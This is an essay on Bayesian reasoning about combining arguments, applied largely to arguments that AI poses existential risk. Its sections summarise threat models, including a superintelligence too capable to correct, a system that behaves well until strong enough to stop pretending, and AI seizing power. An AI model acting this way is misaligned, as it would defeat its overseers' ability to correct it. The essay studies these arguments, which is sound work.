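Likelihood ratios give the same result. Suppose that only two explanations are left, moving molecules at 20% and a vital force at 80%. Both predict that another kind of pollen will move, so seeing it move has a ratio of 1 and leaves these probabilities unchanged, even if we try fifty kinds. But suppose powdered stone has a 95% chance of moving if molecules are responsible and a 5% chance if a vital force is. Seeing it move then has a ratio of 19, which raises the probability of the molecular explanation from 20% to about 83%.

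The same method can expose a false result. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures that biologists named mesosomes. The structures appeared with some ways of preparing the sample but not others, so biologists concluded that the preparation was creating them.

In *Robustness Reexamined* (2025), Margherita Harris accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but argues that it fails for many sets of models. The motion of molecules explains why powder moves in water. But even if a vaccine would end an epidemic, that would not by itself explain why a computer model shows the epidemic ending. We would also have to suppose that the model is a good guide to the epidemic, and we may not be able to suppose this of two models that make incompatible assumptions.

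Harris compares such models to people questioned about a murder. In one room, an investigator knows that exactly one person saw the crime, but not which one. If everyone independently names the same suspect, the investigator should be confident, even though most of them must be guessing or lying. In another room, everyone has promised to give the same answer, whether or not they saw anything, so the answers after the first add no evidence. The first room is like the case in which Orzack and Sober would accept agreement as evidence, since one person there must be reliable. It also shows that agreement can count even when Schupbach's conditions don't hold. They don't hold here because only one person saw the crime, so "they all saw it" can't explain the agreement.

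Many arguments about future AI systems are more like models than experiments. Turner's power-seeking theorem and Tarsney's later argument, which makes fewer assumptions, both find that power is useful for most goals. Their agreement is some evidence that Turner's result was not just a product of the way the theorem shuffles rewards. But it doesn't answer the objection that real AI systems may not choose among their options as the idealised agents in both arguments do, because the two arguments would agree whether or not that objection was right.

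Even when agreement among models supports a result, the support may be weak. Lehtinen argues that agreement can strengthen the indirect links between a result and the evidence without making the result highly probable.

### Many weak arguments or one strong one

Jonah Sinick (2013), in *Many Weak Arguments vs. One Relatively Strong Argument*, turned this reasoning into practical advice. Sinick, a mathematician by training, wanted to know whether reducing AI risk was a good use of charitable money and looked for a single relatively strong argument either way, but new evidence kept changing the answer. Other people seemed to judge such questions better by relying on many weak arguments, including some so weak that Sinick had wondered why anyone mentioned them.

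Sinick's main example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university raises people's earnings. Engineering and computer science graduates earn more on average, many well-paid jobs need quantitative skills, a difficult degree may signal intelligence to employers, and the claim is conventional wisdom. Sinick gives six arguments of this kind and an objection to each. For example, the engineers might have earned more anyway because they were more able to begin with. If each objection has an independent 50% chance of defeating its argument, all six will succeed only about 1.5% of the time. Sinick admits that the objections overlap and settles for about 90% confidence in the claim.

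The 1.5% is the chance that none of the six arguments survives, not the chance that the claim is false. An argument that survives its objection may still be weak, and the claim could be true even if all six fail. To get a credence in the claim, we need a prior probability and a likelihood ratio for each argument. Starting from even odds, six conditionally independent arguments with likelihood ratios of only about 1.44 each would be enough to reach 90%.

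A commenter using the name Unnamed pointed out that people can easily think of weak arguments for the side they favour, but wanting a claim to be true doesn't make an argument for it rigorous. If a clever person could have found six weak arguments whether or not the claim was true, each has a ratio close to 1, and all six together are very little evidence for it. One way to check is to spend an hour arguing for the opposite claim. Someone who quickly finds six equally good reasons to think that quantitative degrees lower earnings should not be much persuaded by the first six. Unnamed thought it safer to compare the best argument on each side.

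Sinick replied that no general rule works and that we have to judge case by case. Elsewhere in the discussion, Sinick suggested looking at how the arguments fail. Arguments that fail in different ways are more likely to be independent, and together they support the conclusion more strongly.

Sinick also thought that a weak argument should still count when stronger ones point the other way. The physicist Roger Penrose believes that quantum effects have something to do with consciousness. Sinick had several fairly strong arguments against this, but felt that the record of great physicists was some evidence for it. Yudkowsky objected that Penrose is wrong, so the method had produced sympathy for a false conclusion. Another commenter answered that nobody could judge the method without knowing Sinick's probabilities before and after using it. Sinick put the probability that Penrose is right at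 about 0.5%, give or take a factor of ten. The weak argument probably did little harm, since it had only kept the probability from falling to zero.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a related distinction in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014). In sequence thinking, we put everything we know into one model, make our best guess at each step, and accept whatever follows. In cluster thinking, we look at a decision from several perspectives, see which choice each one supports, and give more weight to the more robust perspectives. Roughly, Karnofsky counts a perspective as robust if it would still support the same choice after we had learned more or thought about it for longer.

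Suppose we have to choose between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how much good each does per dollar, then reduces the estimates to account for uncertainty. In Karnofsky's example, she cuts the vaccination estimate by 50% twice, and the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn. That leaves 1/8,000 of the space estimate, but the space charity still comes out ahead, so its original estimate must have been more than 2,000 times as high as the one for vaccination. A cluster thinker treats the same calculation as one rather unreliable argument for the space charity. She chooses vaccination because that charity seems better run, experts prefer it, and charities of its type have a better record.

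Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions. One missing or badly estimated number can ruin a single model, but in cluster thinking it affects only one of several perspectives. Karnofsky also cites evidence that forecasters do better when they draw on many considerations. Cluster thinking also limits how much an uncertain argument can matter, so a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

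That limit needs defending against Chappell's point about high stakes, since even a 1% chance of doing 100,000 times as much good is worth 1,000 times as much. Karnofsky answers that a figure so far out of line with everything else is more likely to be a mistake than a discovery. If he is right, the size of the figure is a reason to trust the argument less, though how much less depends on the case.

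Karnofsky recommends cluster thinking for making decisions rather than for forming beliefs. A cluster thinker can choose the vaccination charity without having any view about how likely space colonisation is. But someone who wants a credence that AI alignment is hard would have to ask how much more probable each perspective's conclusion is if alignment is hard than if it is easy.

The method is least reliable when the correct conclusion is an unusual one. One of Karnofsky's perspectives is that conventional wisdom is usually right, so an unusual conclusion needs more robust support than an ordinary one. This is sensible for picking charities, where we have a lot of experience with similar cases. But Karnofsky concedes that good predictions in radically unfamiliar situations often require sequence thinking, and AI systems more capable than people would create such a situation. Karnofsky also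 admits to having resisted some views about the worst global catastrophic risks because they looked like naive chains of logic, and later finding that people had researched them more thoroughly than it first seemed.

Cluster thinkers can be frustrating to argue with because they may find no fault in your reasoning and still give it little weight. Karnofsky advises making the argument more robust, for instance by showing that a quite different model leads to the same conclusion.

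As a middle course, *Some thoughts on deference and inside view models* recommends writing out a full argument for a claim and marking the steps you are taking on faith. It can still be reasonable to believe the claim on heuristic grounds, such as that experts seem worried. Somebody who expects an AI catastrophe mainly because several researchers she respects expect one could try to write down how training would produce a dangerous goal, why nobody would notice, and why nobody could correct it in time. She might find that she has evidence for the first step and is trusting the researchers for the other two.

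## Arguments that share a premise, a source or a motive

The reader who began at 5% and heard five independent arguments, each twice as likely to persuade her if the claim was true as if it was false, ended at 63%. That figure is right only if the things that might make one argument misleading are unrelated to those that might make the others misleading. Arguments about future AI systems rarely meet this condition. She judges all of them with the same intuitions, and many rest on the same assumptions about how the systems will work, so they could all mislead her at once.

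### A limit on what agreement can add

Let s be the probability that her way of judging these arguments is reliable. If it is, each argument has an 80% chance of persuading her when the conclusion is true and a 40% chance when it is false, independently of the others. If it isn't, each argument has an 80% chance of persuading her either way. Assume too that s is the same whether the conclusion is true or false.

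If the conclusion is true, the chance that n arguments all persuade her is 0.8ⁿ, whether or not her judgement works. If the conclusion is false, the chance is s × 0.4ⁿ + (1 − s) × 0.8ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the combined likelihood ratio:

1 / [s × 0.5ⁿ + (1 − s)].

When s is 1, the combined ratio is 2ⁿ, or 32 for five arguments, as before. When s is 0.5, five persuasive arguments have a combined ratio of only about 1.9, which takes her from 5% to about 9%. More arguments would hardly help, because the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as n grows and the ratio stays below 1/(1 − s), which is 2 here. When s is 0.9, five arguments give a ratio of about 7.8, and the limit is 10.

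She should also trust her judgement less. She thought the claim unlikely and then found all five arguments persuasive, as we would expect of someone who finds most arguments persuasive. If she first gave her judgement a 50% chance of tracking the truth, she should now give it about 7%.

The same formula applies when the arguments share a premise, with s as the chance that the premise is true. Someone who never questions the premise will find the arguments just as persuasive if it is false. Checking it often helps more than finding a sixth argument, because raising s from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the limit from 2 to 10. Finding arguments with different weak points can also help. If each of the five depended on a separate assumption with a 50% chance of holding, each would have a ratio of 4/3 and together they would have a ratio of about 4.2, which more such arguments would keep raising.

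Repeated evidence from one source can sometimes support a claim more strongly than evidence from several, though, as the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). Suppose an instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right, and otherwise gives a positive result at random 20% of the time. Two positive results from the same instrument have a combined ratio of about 3.8, compared with about 2.4 for one positive result from each of two such instruments. An unreliable instrument would give two positives only 4% of the time, so the second positive is a good sign that the instrument works. Repeated evidence has this advantage only if unreliable instruments give positive results less than half the time. A reader whose faulty judgement finds 80% of arguments persuasive learns little from being persuaded again, so she still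 does better with variety.

### Safety cases with two legs

Engineers face a similar problem when they must show that software for a nuclear reactor or an aircraft is safe enough to use. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence, and sometimes give it two lines of argument, called "legs", in case one fails. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare this to making a system more dependable by giving its parts different designs.

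In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled a two-legged case for the claim that a system fails less than once in a thousand times it has to act. One leg was thousands of test runs without a failure, and the other was a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. The tests can mislead if the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result is correct, is wrong, and the proof can mislead if the specification is wrong. These doubts are related because a mistake in the specification could easily lead to the same mistake in the oracle.

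In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the specification and the oracle are each 80% likely to be correct, and there is a 70% chance that both are. The remaining doubt about the safety claim is 12% after a successful proof alone, 7.4% after successful testing alone, and 6.2% after both. Treating the two legs as independent and multiplying 12% by 7.4% would give 0.9%. The second leg can help much more under other assumptions. In one case that Littlewood and Wright consider reasonably plausible, it cuts the doubt to a third of its previous level.

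A second leg that goes perfectly can even lower confidence. Their model cautiously assumes that every program will pass if the specification is wrong, but only some will pass if it is correct. A successful proof is therefore some evidence that the specification is wrong, and in the example above it raises the chance of this from 20% to about 33%. If a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, the proof also casts doubt on the tests. Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems, but the reader who found all five arguments persuasive is in much the same situation.

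Assurance 2.0, a newer method for writing assurance cases, separates support for a safety claim from doubts about the argument. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess a case in four ways. The two positive assessments are whether the argument works as a proof and how probable the evidence makes the claim. The two negative ones cover "defeaters", which are specific reasons the argument might fail, and the risks from any doubts that nobody could resolve. The earlier *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) argued that no single measurement can capture all four.

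Separating objections to an argument from evidence against its conclusion would be useful in debates about AI. The fact that five arguments share a premise is a defeater, because it gives us a reason to rely less on them. It isn't evidence that AI is safe, and a reader who treated it that way would be making the argument from fallacy.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby show how the combined confidence from two legs of an argument depends on the overlap between the doubts they remove. If each leg alone justifies 49% confidence, together they justify 74% if they are independent, 49% if they remove exactly the same doubts, and 98% if they remove entirely different ones. Bloomfield and Rushby also require engineers to state, as a separate claim, that the legs are different enough. Suppose testing justifies 95% confidence in a claim about some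 software, and an automated analysis of the code justifies 90%. If the legs are independent, multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. But if the engineers are only 90% sure that the legs are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%.

That is lower than the confidence from testing alone. The second multiplication in effect gives the claim zero probability if the legs overlap. But the tests would still justify 95% confidence in that case, so a better figure is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

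Engineers have also had trouble with calculations like these, which matters to anyone who wants to apply them to arguments about AI. In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposals and found that nine gave implausible results in some cases. They knew of little evidence that any of the twelve would be trustworthy in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids those counterexamples.

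### Arguments that somebody went looking for

Several arguments can also all mislead us because the same motive produced them. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky contrasts two people writing about which box contains a diamond. A curious inquirer examines the boxes and then writes down a conclusion. A clever arguer works for whichever owner pays more, writes down that this owner's box has the diamond, and then looks for reasons. We can learn who paid more from the clever arguer's conclusion, but not which box has the diamond.

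The reasons may still tell us something, depending on how the arguer chose them. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they chose those three flips before seeing the results, the coin is about 89% likely to favour heads. If they wanted you to believe that the coin favours heads, and would have named three heads whenever there were at least three, the probability is about 59%. If they were listing every head they saw, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is about 6%.

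Selection weakens arguments in the same way. Suppose each attempt to find a persuasive argument succeeds 80% of the time if a claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. An argument from a single attempt has a likelihood ratio of 2. But someone determined to defend the claim might try up to five times, and would then find a persuasive argument almost every time if the claim is true and 92% of the time if it is false. If we hear only the successful argument, its ratio is about 1.08. The ratio stays slightly above 1 because, as *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) points out, it is harder to argue convincingly for something false.

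People in the effective altruism movement call one symptom of this kind of search suspicious convergence. Suppose a councillor has long favoured a tram as the best of twenty projects for reducing traffic. When the council decides that it cares mainly about loneliness, he announces that the tram is the best of the twenty for that too. If the two rankings were unrelated, the same project would top both only 5% of the time. They are probably related, since a tram helps people visit their friends. But the best project by one measure is still seldom the best by another, so his attachment to the tram is a likelier explanation for his announcement.

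He might still be right. Because he is biased, he would probably recommend the tram whether or not it was the best choice, so his recommendation is weak evidence. But his bias is no reason to think that trams make people lonely. We would learn more from someone who had started with the problem of loneliness and had no view about trams.

A reason that somebody found after making up their mind can still be a good reason. The motive matters most when we have to trust the arguer not to have left anything out, and much less when we can check the argument ourselves. A valid proof, for example, is valid whatever made the mathematician look for it. Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument on the grounds that it was selected. Someone who already knows her own side's best arguments has no reason to think there are more, so she should accept the facts on the other side as evidence.

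### Ten arguments and their premises

At a 2019 conference on advanced AI, the researcher Richard Ngo noticed that people had very different reasons for thinking that AI safety was important. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, separated six arguments and thought a person could believe any one of them without the others:

1. A superintelligent system will pursue some goal as hard as it can, its goal will not quite match human values, and it will become too capable to correct before anyone notices.
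2. Even if we knew exactly what we wanted such a system to do, we don't know how to make one that tries to do it.
3. AI systems much like today's will come to run the economy, competition will punish anyone who slows down to align them, and people will gradually lose the ability to correct them.
4. No human being could safely hold absolute power for a very long time, so a system that faithfully carries out one person's values is not enough.
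5. People could use AI to invent weapons, entrench a dictatorship or attack infrastructure, or could cause a disaster by accident.
6. AI will have very large effects, so it is worth trying to steer them. In a stronger version, AI will make humans the second most intelligent species and will probably end up in control.

In a later note on the same post, Ngo no longer counted the fourth argument as a problem of AI safety, and he described the first three and the stronger version of the sixth as facets of one argument. A reader who had given each of those four facets a ratio of 2 and multiplied them to get 16 should therefore have used a much lower figure, perhaps not far above 2.

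*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), a later and longer list from the research group AI Impacts, warns that the arguments often don't use independent evidence or describe independent scenarios. Some describe the same route to the same catastrophe in different terms. The table below sorts the arguments by premise. The entries marked "implied" are judgement calls, because the summaries are short.

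| Argument | AI systems act on goals of their own | AI systems become abler than people | Losing control would be bad for people | AI greatly speeds up change | Another main premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Stated | Implied | – | – | Developers fail to give the systems suitable goals |
| Second species | Implied | Stated | Implied | – | Abler species dominate others |
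| Loss of control via inferiority | Implied | Stated | Stated | – | People hand most decisions to AI systems |
| Loss of control via speed | – | – | Stated | Stated | People cannot react quickly enough |
| Human non-alignment | – | – | – | – | People with far more power would choose futures that others find catastrophic |
| Catastrophic tools | – | – | – | Stated | Dangerous technologies remain to be invented |
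| Powerful black boxes | – | – | – | – | Systems that nobody understands have more unwanted effects |
| Multi-agent dynamics | – | – | – | – | Competition can leave everyone worse off |
| Large impacts | – | – | – | – | Large impacts bring large risks |
| Expert opinion | – | – | – | – | The experts are good judges of the risk |

The first three arguments all assume that AI systems will become more capable than people and act on goals of their own. Bales and colleagues cite Eric Drexler's view that building advanced AI systems without such goals is both possible and desirable. If developers did so, all three arguments would lose most of their force at once, while the arguments about human non-alignment and catastrophic tools would be unaffected.

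Expert opinion overlaps with the other nine arguments, because the experts presumably formed their views partly by hearing them. A reader who has already weighed those arguments should give expert opinion less weight than she would if she had heard nothing else. All ten arguments also require AI to have very large effects on the world, but a shared premise does little to weaken their combined force if it is nearly certain. If this one has a 99% chance of being true, the combined ratio can't exceed 100.

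Several of the ten arguments have little bearing on whether alignment is hard. People could use a perfectly aligned system to design a weapon or to impose their values on everyone else. These dangers add to the total risk of an AI catastrophe, but they don't make alignment any harder.

When AI Impacts invited readers to vote on which arguments they found compelling, some commenters were surprised that expert opinion came last. Another commenter objected to asking for each argument's likelihood ratio, because the ratios are not conditionally independent.

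Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who worked on the list, also polled about 570 Americans and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024). They asked people for the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them one argument, and then asked again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The argument from expert opinion again did worst. One commenter thought this was reasonable, because the argument told people that experts put the risk at around 5%, and many respondents had started with a higher estimate.

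As a control, some people saw an argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music. They rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, which Grace and Young took as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. A commenter replied that it was a good argument about music and that people may have rated it as one. The changes in probability fit that explanation fairly well, since the music argument was the third worst at making people more worried. Controls like this directly test whether someone's judgement tracks the truth, and a reader could try one on herself by judging how persuasive she finds an argument she knows to be irrelevant.

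### Why the arguments changed

Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) describes how the reasons for worrying about AI changed after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Bostrom's case combined the alignment problem with an assumption that AI capabilities would jump suddenly. The jump explained how one system could overpower everybody else, why people could not solve alignment by trial and error, and why a system might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Bostrom concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely.

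Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later dropped the assumption of a jump but still attributed the danger to misalignment. In their version, people gradually hand the economy over to misaligned systems, and human values lose their influence. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away what people value, none of which requires a jump or a failure of alignment. Adamczewski notes that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones.

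This could be rationalisation. Ngo called it a warning sign when a field keeps its conclusions but changes its reasons for them, especially if people consider those conclusions socially important. People who already accepted the conclusion might also have felt less need to work out the new arguments fully, which would explain the missing detail.

The field could also be fixing flaws in its arguments. Ngo compares AI safety researchers to people worrying about nuclear weapons before anyone had built them, an analogy he credits to Beth Barnes. Those people might have feared deliberate use, accidents, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political instability. Their reasons would have varied as much as AI safety researchers' reasons do, and some would have turned out wrong, but the people would have been right to worry.

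Individual people may not have changed their reasons much, either. A commenter on Ngo's post recalled that many of the supposedly new arguments had appeared in early discussions but received less emphasis. A commenter on Adamczewski's piece suggested that people who worried about misuse in 2010 had been outside the group at the time. The conclusion also changed somewhat. Christiano and Grace did not commit to calling the harm existential, and Adamczewski thought the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential. The practical conclusion that people should work on AI changed least.

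Ngo thought the shift would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety if newcomers had rejected the original arguments or the original proponents had changed their minds. Another commenter objected that some shifting would happen even if the field were important, so it counts as evidence only if there is more than we would expect in that case. Ngo answered that the expected amount is not a special point. Bayes' rule supports Ngo, because the strength of the evidence also depends on how much shifting we would expect if the field were unimportant. Suppose this much shifting was 60% likely if the danger is real and 80% likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75, so someone who began 10% confident that the danger is real should fall to about 7.7%, even though the shift was more likely than not either way.

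We would learn more from changes in people's estimates than from changes in their arguments. Someone who feared a catastrophe mainly because she expected a sudden jump should have become less worried when she stopped expecting one, at least until she heard the newer arguments. If her estimate never moved, either she had not relied on the jump or the arguments were not affecting her estimate. Some priorities have changed, however. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction?* reports that longtermists now worry less than they did a decade ago about events that would kill everyone, and more about dangers such as extreme concentration of power. One possible reason is that alignment now looks more promising, but the post also lists sociological explanations as plausible and leaves open how much weight to give the change.

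## Multiplying the steps of a single argument

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one long argument can make its conclusion look too improbable, which is the opposite of the error that can come from multiplying the likelihood ratios of overlapping arguments. Critics often object that the case for an AI catastrophe has too many steps. Joe Carlsmith's version, for example, has six premises. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and each has an 80% chance, multiplying gives only a 26% chance that they all happen.

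That figure comes from the chain rule. The definition of conditional probability gives P(A and B) = P(A)P(B|A), and using it again for a third step gives

P(A and B and C) = P(A)P(B|A)P(C|A and B).

Each further step multiplies the running total by the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose there are six steps, each with a probability of 80% given the earlier ones. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the first step happens in 80, and the first two both happen in 64. The remaining four steps cut the number to about 51, 41, 33 and finally 26.

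### The chance of one route

All six steps happen in 26 of the 100 futures, but the catastrophe might still happen by a different route in some of the other 74. An old puzzle about ancestry shows how much less likely one route can be than the outcome it leads to. If you multiply the chances that each pair of your ancestors would meet and have the particular child they had, your existence looks almost impossible. But the product is only the probability of your particular family tree. The probability that anyone would be alive today is far higher, because if those couples had never met, other couples would have had other children.

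As with doubtful premises, we still have to add the residual probability. If the catastrophe has a 30% chance when at least one step fails, its total probability is about 48%. The total is 26% only if the catastrophe requires all six steps.

Whether a step is necessary for the conclusion often depends on how it is worded. The step "An AI system copies itself onto the internet" is not necessary for people to lose control of AI, because they might hand over control willingly. The step "People become unable to stop the system" is much closer to being necessary, and also more probable, because it covers more ways of losing control.

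### Six stages of doom

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the narrowing of the field, the gathering of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

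By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. A 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74%. He went on to win. Yudkowsky, writing while the race was still open, granted that a low starting figure might have been reasonable but blamed the method. He used the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for making a claim look improbable by splitting it into many steps and multiplying moderate probabilities. He thought people who do this tend to make three mistakes.

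The most important mistake is failing to update on the earlier steps. Suppose Trump was either a strong candidate with a 90% chance at every stage or a weak one with a 10% chance, and we thought these equally likely. His chance of passing any one stage, considered alone, would be 50%, and multiplying six of those together gives 1.6%. But a candidate who survives one stage is probably a strong one, so his chance of passing the second stage, given that he passed the first, is 82%. At the third it is 89%, and at each later stage about 90%. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives 27%, 17 times the original answer. Once he has passed four stages, he has an 81% chance of passing the last two.

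People may know the rule and still fail to follow it. Yudkowsky suspects that we change our minds much less when we imagine a surprise than when we live through one. For example, someone in August 2015 could suppose that Trump had won the early contests and still picture him as being as weak a candidate as she thought he was then.

People also avoid extreme probabilities. For Trump to have a 74% chance of passing two stages, he needed something like 90% at one and 80% at the other, and anyone who has read about overconfidence will hesitate to write such numbers down. This hesitation matters more in a long argument. If an argument has 20 steps, and each is 99% likely given the ones before, the whole argument has an 82% chance of holding. Someone who refuses to go above 90% for any step will put it at 12% at most, and a sceptic who wants a lower answer can get one by adding steps.

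Splitting a step should leave the argument's total probability unchanged. If a step has a 50% chance and we divide it in two, the new probabilities still have to multiply to about 50%, such as 71% and 71%, or 55% and 91%. A reader who gives both halves 60% has cut the probability of the original step to 36% without learning anything new.

The remaining mistake is ignoring other routes to the outcome. Yudkowsky thought this mistake was not critical to Silver's forecast. The later Arbital version cites Trump's nomination as an example of it, because he won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention. But this looks more like a failure to update, since a candidate who arrives with a majority of the delegates is almost certain to survive the endgame.

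### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky advises against ever reasoning this way. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has replied, half joking, that it is also a fallacy to treat the chain rule as false, since it is true. Byrnes agrees that people misuse it by treating optional steps as required or by forgetting to condition on the earlier steps. Correcting these errors in the inputs doesn't always raise the resulting probability. Byrnes describes developers who fix one problem after another in an AI system, but only after each has appeared. If an optimist's argument ends with the same developers preventing the next problem before it appears, that step should get a lower probability because they didn't prevent the earlier ones.

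Yudkowsky's "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy was a model of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. The programmer Jeff Kaufman had listed many things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defended the model point by point. A footnote to the original had explained that each figure assumed nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. For example, he thought simulating a revived brain was unlikely to cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had left out other routes to revival because he found none worth including, and he put the chance of physically reviving a frozen body, instead of scanning the brain and simulating it, below 0.1%. He also denied being a motivated sceptic,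 saying he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand how high the answer must be for him to sign up.

Kaufman conceded that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, a problem he later fixed. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprises in a row and take them all in, and called this a reason to trust such predictions less. The person who reposted Yudkowsky's essay gave an example. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to and including long-term storage. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. In that case, revival technology would also be more likely to exist, and most of the later risks would shrink. Correcting about 30 separate probabilities in this way is daunting.

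As evidence that the method works, Kaufman pointed to businesses that estimate how many people will complete a purchase by estimating the share who get through each step and multiplying. He thinks this works much better than guessing the overall share. But a business can measure these conditional probabilities by counting how many earlier customers got through each step, which nobody can do for cryonics or superhuman AI.

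Kaufman also objected that two examples, Silver's forecast and his own model, are too few to show whether the method usually helps or hurts. Silver later blamed himself for having "acted like a pundit" and for not building a proper statistical model. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) mostly accepts this diagnosis. Silver also suggested a starting probability of 10–12% would have been better. Trump's win was five or six times as likely under that estimate as under 2%, so the win is fair evidence that 2% was too low.

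The Trump forecast is much weaker evidence against multiplying stages, because people chose this example after seeing how badly the forecast was doing. Anyone who gives fifty long shots a 2% chance each should expect one of them to win. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that Silver's team had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates who did not win the nomination. Nobody would cite a 2% forecast for either of them as a fallacy. The gap between 25% and 74% is also weaker evidence than it seems. In March, traders knew how comfortably Trump had passed the first four stages, whereas in August Silver would have had to average over comfortable and narrow wins.

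### Judging the whole and judging the parts

Some psychological research on how people judge combinations of events favours splitting a claim into steps. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they judged a series largely by the probability of its parts, which leads to overestimating the chance that everything in it happens. Seven events in a row at 90% each have only a 48% chance, but someone who focuses on the 90% will expect a higher figure. Practice may not remove the bias. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that more experience with the single events brought people's estimates closer to the true probabilities but did not reduce the overestimation.

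People can even judge a combination more probable than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken and very bright woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% of the students chose the second.

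Professional analysts made the same kind of error. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and gave an average of 0.47%. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe. A detailed story about an AI system seizing power could become more convincing in the same way, even though each extra detail makes the full story less probable.

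Considering the parts separately gives some protection. In another of these experiments, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. That share was 31% when students also had to estimate the percentage of men over 55 before judging the combination, 25% when they estimated how many men out of 100 instead of percentages, and 11% with both changes. Picturing 100 futures might also help a reader of AI arguments.

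This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument. The students who got the Linda problem wrong judged a whole combination by how well it fitted together. In the multiple-stage fallacy, people estimate the probability of each part and combine the estimates with the chain rule. The same reader could therefore overestimate the probability of a story about an AI catastrophe when she reads it, and underestimate it after scoring its steps.

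Other experiments give some support to the suspicion that a long list of steps makes failure look more likely. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) reports that people judge an event to be more probable when its description is "unpacked" into specific possibilities, and less probable when the alternatives are unpacked. A list of six stages at which Trump might fail unpacks his defeat in this way.

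Doctors show this effect too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. The others saw the same two diagnoses, three more, and "none of the above". They gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

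In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians read about a heart attack patient. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. When Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99%.

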